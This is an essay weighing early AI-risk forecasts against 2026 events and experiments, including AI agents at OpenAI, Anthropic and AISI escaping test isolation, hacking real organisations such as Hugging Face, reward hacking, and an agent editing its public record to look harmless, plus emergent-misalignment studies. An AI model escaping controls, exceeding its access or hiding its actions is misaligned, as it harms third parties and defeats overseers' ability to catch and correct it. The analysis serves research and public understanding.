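In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment during tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they got around the controls keeping them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff linked it to the attack the next day. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how much it mattered.

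The agents took some private data and login details from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds that the agents got into four accounts on four online services, and that most of their roughly 17,600 actions in the main attack failed.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that it had published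 ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

AISI discovered its case on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm but called the incident serious.

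Only OpenAI's case tests whether an AI can get past a technical barrier that its developers trusted. Anthropic had left its models connected by accident, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its barrier, and its models still got past it. This confirms the weak claim, that a confined AI could get out, and the models were far short of superintelligent.

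The incident doesn't confirm that every form of confinement would fail. OpenAI had other defences that it wasn't using in these tests, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely.

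The number of tests also matters. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and most developers would accept that chance of failure for a single run. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several failures at that rate. An event that is unlikely on any one run may be very likely to happen eventually, so "it could happen" was a stronger claim than the early writers' critics might have thought.

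### Did the models mean to escape?

The agents at OpenAI reached the internet on purpose, but apparently to pass a test. OpenAI says they were mainly looking for answers to cheat with, a case of reward hacking, and that they rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When it tried destructive commands, it used a setting that simulates their effects without causing them.

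Anthropic changed its mind about why its models had acted as they did. On 30 July it thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation, as they had been told. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task. The company said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

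Experiments support the later view. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated copies of the AISI test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

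Still, in its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide from oversight. The models' actions reached the outside world, but Claude itself stayed on Anthropic's systems and didn't copy itself anywhere, whereas the early debate imagined the machine itself escaping. AISI's case looks worse in one respect, because after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier public activity to seem harmless.

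Chalmers wrote about what would happen if "it" wanted to escape, as though there would be a single AI with a single will. OpenAI's agents disagreed with each other. Some refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped its attack on its own when it realised the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns.

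None of these incidents was decisive. The companies and AISI stopped the tests, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, and the damage was limited. But people took a long time to notice some of them. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, and OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet since May. A more capable system with more harmful goals could do a lot of damage in that time.

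### Confirmation or ordinary carelessness?

Some people think the incidents confirm what AI safety researchers had been saying for years. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) made roughly this argument, and OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the attack on Hugging Face the first publicly known case of its kind, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

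Others see familiar security mistakes and programs optimizing for a test score. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) accepted that AI was making real advances in offensive security but urged people in the field to keep the incident in perspective. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*) that the model wasn't malicious and was "just doing what it was optimized to do". He compared it to the genie in *Aladdin*.

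Torr's comparison is close to Yudkowsky's own, and Omohundro and Soares also expected machines to do harm without malice, so the two readings overlap. The narrow pursuit of a test score is therefore what these writers warned about, so it would be unfair to count it against them. They also deserve some credit because the sceptics' remedy was tried, at OpenAI at least, and failed.

But this confirms their ideas about goals more than their ideas about boxes. Yudkowsky's game tested whether an AI could talk a human guard into letting it out, and as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's models didn't get out that way. His rules didn't count technical escapes as wins, though he noted in them that a real AI could obviously use a limited internet connection to get loose.

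Carelessness was also a real factor, since Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if its tests had been properly isolated. A defender of the early writers can reply that careless people will also be in charge of much more capable systems. This is a good reason to worry, but it is a forecast about organisations, whereas Yudkowsky claimed that even a careful organisation would fail because the machine would be so much more intelligent than the people confining it.

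If the incidents were mostly due to poor security, better isolation should largely end them, but if they were early signs of what Yudkowsky and Chalmers expected, more capable models will keep getting out of better boxes. Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident provides some early evidence about how willing newer models are to attack. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The replica measures whether a model will attack when it has the chance, so it can't show whether a well-built box would hold a model trying to leave.

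## Did they foresee how AI would be built, and how soon?

Nobody knows yet whether more capable models will keep escaping as containment improves. The people who warned about such escapes also made forecasts about the technology itself, which are easier to check because many of the dates have passed.

### Yudkowsky's dates

In *Nanotechnology*, an email he sent as a teenager, Yudkowsky (1996) expected the singularity "in approximately 2025". By the singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He based this estimate on computing power.

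1. Computers double in power every 18 months. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the computers of 1996 performed 10¹².
2. Closing that gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, so computers should match human researchers around 2021.
3. Computers then do the research. Each doubling still takes 18 months of the researchers' own time, but the researchers keep getting faster, so the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on. These add up to three years, after which computing power "goes to infinity".

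He called these arguments "actually totally implausible", but wrote in the same email that human history would end in less than thirty years.

His dates soon became much earlier. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for building a self-improving AI and said 2005 would be better. He said 2010 was a deadline rather than the most likely date, because he expected nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, to wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first.

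Other statements from the period were real forecasts, and Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes several. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither prediction came true. By 2013 he was thinking on much longer timescales, and in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) he mentioned in passing a dangerous AI project "30 years from now".

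His first forecast, made when he knew the least, may turn out to be the closest. He became more confident as his picture of the technology became more detailed, but the detail made his forecasts worse.

There are fair objections to holding these dates against Yudkowsky. He was about twenty in 1999, he has disowned his writing from those years, and Garfinkel admits he deliberately chose bad predictions. Garfinkel still thinks the nanotechnology forecast matters because it resembles Yudkowsky's current view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon.

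### Ninety-five other dates

Errors this large were normal. Two researchers at MIRI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong and colleagues excluded dates after 2100 and still found a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else, so expertise seems to have made no difference.

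More than a third of the forecasters, whenever they were writing, expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years later. For example, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978, 16 years later. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years later.

Forecasts like these aren't independent either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or from people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

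With dates this spread out, some forecasters will be nearly right by luck. If the dates followed a bell curve centred on the correct year, about one forecaster in seven would come within five years of it. This is a reason to examine the reasoning behind a successful forecast, as Armstrong did with Dreyfus.

### Counting computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Shane Legg look good by this standard. In 1988, Moravec estimated that supercomputers would match the computing power of the human brain before 2010, and that personal computers would do so by 2030. Since about 2008, Legg has expected human-level AI around 2028. Both relied on the growth of computing power, which has turned out to be central to progress in AI.

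But Moravec's method could predict only when the hardware would be ready. In the early 2000s, supercomputers reached the speed he had specified, but nobody knew how to make them think. Vernor Vinge allowed for more uncertainty. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that range.

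By 2008 Yudkowsky had rejected the method behind his own 1996 forecast. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he called Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a red herring" that couldn't be used to predict when AI would arrive. This was reasonable at the time. Armstrong and his colleagues distinguish problems that need "grind", meaning steady work and resources, from problems that need insight, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Insight is much harder to predict.

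AI companies have since reduced a surprising amount of the problem to grind, meaning steady work that needs no new ideas, by training similar programs on more data with more computing power. The distinction between grind and insight now looks less clear, since AI built this way has proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

### What AI would be made of

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky expected building a mind to take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding". He wrote that it was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and that adding a lot of knowledge wouldn't be enough either. He considered the best existing AI to be Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from games to chip design. The Singularity Institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for building a mind.

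Companies later built language models largely from a few simple principles, a lot of hardware and a lot of knowledge. The principles took ingenuity to find, but the models' abilities came from training a neural network, not from programmers writing them one by one. A neural network is a web of simple units, and during training a program adjusts the connections between them to improve the outputs.

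Yudkowsky's readers disagree about whether he dismissed neural networks. Some remember him preferring designs whose reasoning people could follow, while others remember him saying only that there were many approaches and no good way to tell which would work. The plan supports the narrower criticism that he didn't expect simple learning methods to go so far.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, one reader, luzr, suggested that an AI's code would be "relatively small" and that the mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned connections. This describes a language model well, but it was one comment among dozens, so its significance is easy to overstate.

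The plan contains some better forecasts that Garfinkel doesn't list. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so it would take an industry. He wanted that industry to grow by selling help to programmers, because "source code is the natural domain of AI". Help with programming has since become one of the main things AI companies sell. But after founding the Singularity Institute in 2000, he replaced this picture with a less accurate one, in which a private research team might manage alone.

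### The argument with Hanson

According to MIRI, the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson was about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, a process the two called "foom". They debated again in person in 2011. In Yudkowsky's scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team finds some deep insights and writes a program that can rewrite itself and soon overtakes the rest of the world.

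He estimated that building such a program would take about ten more insights: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He thought the brain's design must be fairly simple, because human DNA would fit into 750 megabytes and he believed most of it was junk. He also argued that a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference, since chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but do no science. He admitted that the estimate of ten was one of the "more intuitive, less easily quantified" parts of his case. The estimate is a clear example of expert intuition, and nobody had ever made such a count and learned whether it was right.

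Hanson thought that minds, like cities, depend mostly on what they contain. Few people would move to a new desert city with a better street plan than New York's, because New York's advantage is the people and businesses it already has. Likewise, a cleverly designed program that knew hardly anything would stay far behind a world full of accumulated knowledge. He also pointed out that the places where farming and industry began had gained only a modest lead over the rest. He gave the basement scenario a "small chance" and was glad someone was working on it.

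| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ingredient | A few deep insights into design | A large stock of knowledge and skills | Learning from huge amounts of data, with huge computing power |
| Likely builder | A small team | Many competing groups | A few very large companies |
| Likely route | A program that rewrites its own code | Software copies of human brains | Neural networks |
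| Speed | Probably under a week, or over a century | An economy that doubles every week to month | Rapid progress over years |

Hanson did better on the first two rows, though not because he foresaw neural networks. He had praised Cyc, Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts, but language models did not get their knowledge that way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Hanson's economic forecast was not cautious either.

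Yudkowsky based his forecast of speed on an argument about scale. He supposed that an AI would complete its rapid self-improvement in either fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because it was unlikely to land in the narrow range between them. At two billion steps a second, the first would take less than a week and the second more than a century. He called this a "pretty naive version" of his case. It is naive because the range between the two, which covers everything from a week to a century, is narrow only on a logarithmic scale.

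A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* also objected that people would do the early work of improving the AI, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for parts. The human timescale is therefore a natural starting point, and progress at that pace wouldn't be a coincidence.

The essay also argued that self-improvement should either "peter out" or "go FOOM", since steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's own equation for reinvested improvement,

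dy/dt = my

allows any speed at all. Here y is ability and m is how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If m is 0.1 a year, ability doubles every seven years, and if m is 10, it doubles every 25 days. Yudkowsky could answer that m would itself change as the AI improved, but he had no estimate of how much.

Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. Nothing has yet tested that claim directly, because it concerns what happens after an AI can take over its own improvement. But AI was also expected to have little effect on the world before then and to need little computing power, and both expectations were wrong. Yudkowsky has since conceded that neural networks became capable faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

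### Is AI now speeding itself up?

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a good test for whether a technology drives its own improvement. He imagined giving Intel's chip designers computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that they would take 17 months to double computing power instead of 18, so slow computers were not what limited them. But if the designers' minds ran on the chips, each new chip would speed up all later research.

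In November 2026, METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic. With access to internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. If so, taking the AI away would slow progress substantially, so the feedback is far stronger than Yudkowsky thought it was at Intel.

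However, he also distinguished a one-off gain from a sustained one. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest gets a slightly higher income for good, whereas someone who keeps reinvesting the interest gets exponential growth. Similarly, AI might double the speed of research once, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. A comparison of two periods can't show which is happening. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. METR's estimate is one of the first rough measurements of anything like this.

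The result partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It makes Yudkowsky's feedback loop look real, which most people would not have granted in 2008. But the speed-up came at a large company with enormous computing resources, while people were still running the research and outsiders could measure it. Rivals have also kept up. In November, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the same conjecture about permanents and determinants. So far this looks more like Hanson's competing groups than one program leaving everyone behind, though a sudden jump could still come later.

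### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did better in a later disagreement with Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress more gradually. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

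In July 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) relayed OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had reached gold-medal level. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, with the olympiad's own coordinators marking its answers. According to a comment under Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

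Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. But neither forecast was good. Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A prediction market on the same question was at 58% before one reader bet it down to 40%.

The bet also provided little evidence about sudden takeoff. Christiano called it a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said, though, that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a very sudden one) from 30% to 50%, or by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Google DeepMind's system didn't solve the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

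Christiano's record shows that the verdict on a forecast can change. In 2018 and 2019 he expected most of the computing power used to train advanced AI to go into reinforcement learning, as it had in DeepMind's game-playing systems. Language models then learned most of what they knew by predicting text, and in 2023 he wrote that he had definitely been wrong. About a year later, companies began releasing reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Someone then asked him whether he had really been as wrong as he thought. The question was fair because reinforcement learning had become much more important again, but that doesn't show his original forecast about computing power was right.

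### What did everyone else expect?

Early safety researchers look better when compared with the rest of the AI profession. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in which 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from their field's earlier overconfidence.

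That lesson made many of them too cautious. Most AI researchers, with some exceptions, didn't expect progress as fast as it has been since the early 2020s, and many dismissed the whole subject, as Scott Aaronson did when he first read Yudkowsky. One commenter on the olympiad bet thought most people in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, would have put the chance of a gold medal above 16%. But Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have sided with him.

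Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking seriously the possibility of AI within his lifetime when doing so could make someone look like a crank. The credit is limited because he expected nanotechnology just as confidently and even sooner, and someone who expects every dramatic technology to arrive soon will eventually be right about one of them.

### Does a wrong picture of AI undermine the warnings?

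The warning about stated goals hardly depended on how people would build AI, and researchers have found many cases of reward hacking in neural networks that are very different from Eurisko.

The warning that people would get only one chance depended much more on a sudden takeoff. Garfinkel points out that writers often began by arguing for one and built the rest of their case on it. If AI improves over several years, people can find mistakes in weaker systems and correct them before the systems become too powerful.

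Being wrong about takeoff can greatly weaken the case for catastrophe without removing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 80% after a sudden takeoff and 20% after a gradual one. Someone who is 90% sure that takeoff will be sudden should put the overall risk at 74%. If they reduce that 90% to 30%, the risk falls to 38%. In later comments on his post, Garfinkel made a similarly limited claim, saying that the arguments in the early 2000s had too many gaps to justify great confidence in a sudden takeoff.

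Christiano had a more accurate picture of the technology. By his own account, he expected as early as 2015 that language models would work well as agents, and that AI systems would be good at predicting what people would approve of long before they became dangerous. He still worried that these systems would deceive the people overseeing them. So a person can take the danger seriously without expecting a small group to build a powerful AI in isolation.

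Yudkowsky thinks the way companies build AI has made the danger worse. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that he now considers Friendly AI a failed project because modern systems are "black boxes", which he thinks are nearly impossible to align. This makes some sense, because he had hoped to design a mind that its makers understood, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. But his old arguments about programs that rewrite their own code can't support this conclusion, which needs evidence from neural networks. That evidence is mixed. Neural networks learned to understand language surprisingly early, but they sometimes act against instructions they understand.

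## Has judgement improved now that experiments are possible?

The early writers could not train a powerful AI and watch what it did. Researchers now do this routinely and often get a clear answer quickly. If Kahneman and Klein are right that good intuition comes from prompt feedback, these researchers should be better than the early writers at predicting how AI systems will behave.

### An accident with insecure code

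One of the few direct tests is the emergent misalignment experiment described earlier, which began by accident. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that his team had been studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and it gave itself a low score. Jan Betley, a member of the team, wondered whether the model really was misaligned and asked it questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis.

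*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in full. In the training examples, the user asked for ordinary code and the assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The 20% figure for malicious answers comes from eight questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o never gave malicious answers to those questions.

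The team had picked those eight questions partly because they brought out the effect. On a longer list that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Most of the time the model still answered like ordinary GPT-4o, for example by choosing Gandhi as a dinner guest.

Evans's first thought was that the training had broken the model, so the team ran several comparisons. When they took the security holes out of the examples, the misalignment almost disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they left the holes in but had the user ask for them, for instance to teach a security class. So the code alone didn't cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

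### Is the effect weak in other models?

Critics have noted that the effect is weak in some open models, which anyone can download. Evans agreed in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that weaker models such as Qwen and Llama showed much less of it after training on the insecure code. He suspects that a model has to detect the security hole and infer that an inexperienced user will be fooled, because otherwise it would not identify the examples as malicious.

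Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used data whose harm is easier to recognise: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, this produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in open models of many sizes, including tiny ones. Larger models generally showed more of it, though Google's Gemma models were an exception.

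Another worry is that almost any narrow training might do this. When someone trained a model on crude jokes about excrement, Evans replied that a fair test needed a comparison with similar but clean answers, because even benign training can produce misaligned answers 1 or 2% of the time. That could explain small effects, but not a rate of 20%, or the roughly 50% that Betley and his colleagues found with the newer GPT-4.1.

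### Who saw it coming?

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict what the experiment would find, without revealing that it already had the result. According to Turner and colleagues, the answers showed that the result was "highly unexpected". Evans hadn't expected it either. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would have thought the model would stay helpful and harmless on ordinary questions, because OpenAI's training service usually preserves a model's behaviour outside the training examples. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't have predicted it.

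Asking people beforehand was a good idea, because the result is easy to explain afterwards. In the same comment, Evans agreed that nothing in 6,000 examples of insecure code discourages a model from behaving badly elsewhere. He has also suggested that an assistant that is malicious in general resembles the characters in a model's human-written training data more closely than one that is malicious only when writing Python. Both explanations sound obvious now, but Evans knows of no theory that predicted the result.

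The survey is a limited test of judgement. Evans called it "a little survey", and one that small can show that the people asked were surprised, but not what share of the field would have been. A bigger problem is that a team is most likely to run a survey like this when it already has a surprising result. Measuring how good researchers' intuition is would require collecting predictions for every experiment in some group, including those that turned out as expected.

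Some pessimists about AI say emergent misalignment didn't surprise them. They had always thought that training would generalise in ways nobody could foresee, and that the only safe prediction was that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. On this view, fixing emergent misalignment in particular would leave the underlying problem unsolved, because training will go on to produce different surprises.

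The pessimists deserve only a little credit, because their prediction fits so many possible results. If a pessimist had given a 95% chance that experiments of this sort would turn up something strange and harmful, and an optimist had given 50%, the result would favour the pessimist by less than two to one. If someone had given this specific result a 10% chance when everyone else gave it 1%, it would favour that person by ten to one.

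The details also fit badly with a common pessimistic prediction, that a misaligned machine would have alien, incomprehensible goals, like the paperclip maker's. These models behaved more like cartoon villains, apparently because their training data contained so many of them. A recognisable villain may be easier to detect than a mind with goals nobody has thought of, but it is still worrying that training can produce one by mistake.

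### Did the surprise teach anyone to predict the next one?

Evans's team has since had more practice with strange generalisation than almost anyone, and its record since then is mixed.

Evans's team did produce a related effect on purpose. To test whether a model could become misaligned without seeing any bad behaviour, they trained one on 90 innocuous facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the facts identifies Hitler on its own, but together they led the model to give its name as Adolf Hitler and express his political views. Evans says the team had to adjust the set-up slightly to get this result, so it wasn't a clean prediction, but nobody would have thought to try the experiment without the earlier result.

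Other findings were also accidental. The team trained a model to use obsolete 19th-century names for birds, and it began to respond as if it were the 19th century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This happens with some models and not others, and the team doesn't yet know why. Anthropic had a more serious surprise with some "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer every request so that it can measure dangerous abilities. Evans says Anthropic wanted these models only to be obedient, but they turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, and staff were already using them internally.

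Intuition about people can mislead researchers too. In one experiment, a team gave a model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any numbers that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls about 60% of the time. This worked well only when both models came from the same original model, so the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could find. As Evans points out, a person who became fond of owls wouldn't start choosing different numbers.

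Measurement may eventually do better than intuition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow training. The recordings helped predict how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be after that training. The researchers are cautious about some of these signals, but their approach somewhat resembles Goldberg's formulas, which were built to copy clinicians' judgements of patients and proved more accurate than the clinicians.

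### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments avoid the selection problem in Evans's survey because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows which answers will be surprising. The largest one about threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on a relevant subject or superforecasters, people who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments.

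The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The organisers hoped that accuracy on questions with earlier deadlines would help show which group to believe.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

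Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
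| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Yudkowsky had put the chance of the olympiad gold above 16% in his bet with Christiano, so on this question an early alignment writer did better than either group.

The experts' better score than the superforecasters here may not reflect a deeper understanding of AI. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and they were less accurate. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect more from it, which improves their score only when progress is fast.

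Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same with political experts two decades earlier. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### A panel and a million-dollar problem

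In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects new forecasts every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

One of LEAP's first questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers in August and September 2025. The median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

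The answer came about a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can ever break down. According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents found a case where the equations do break down, a stretched, inward-spiralling vortex, and the company checked the proof by computer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and noted that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together.

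LEAP asked forecasters for their reasons, so we can see whose were better. Many who gave low odds said these problems need deep new concepts, which current AI couldn't supply. One expert in the subject wrote that AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative work at all. Another forecaster quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

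Those who gave high odds often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and off by only a couple of months, though another company solved it first. He could see unpublished work, which is much closer to real feedback than anything the sceptics had. But company leaders' predictions are not reliable in general. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

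The experts' forecast for 2027 will almost certainly still get an excellent score. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the prize institute does, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", giving a forecast of 10% a Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been about the mathematics alone, the score would have been 0.81. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he calls finding such details "super satisfying". He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median in either group, but that question could also resolve as "no", since the only prize awarded so far took more than seven years.

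So a tournament can give prompt and unambiguous feedback about the wrong thing. Forecasters who study the 2027 result will learn to read rules carefully, which is a different skill from understanding AI.

Another of LEAP's questions had a similar difficulty. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that a rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could be nearly certain that 23% of the panel would say so without giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected its report, but the panel's vote will still decide the answer.

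### Correcting for the last mistake

Forecasts of AI progress can go out of date before the survey collecting them closes. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert takes, AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The record was then 1.5 hours, but on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

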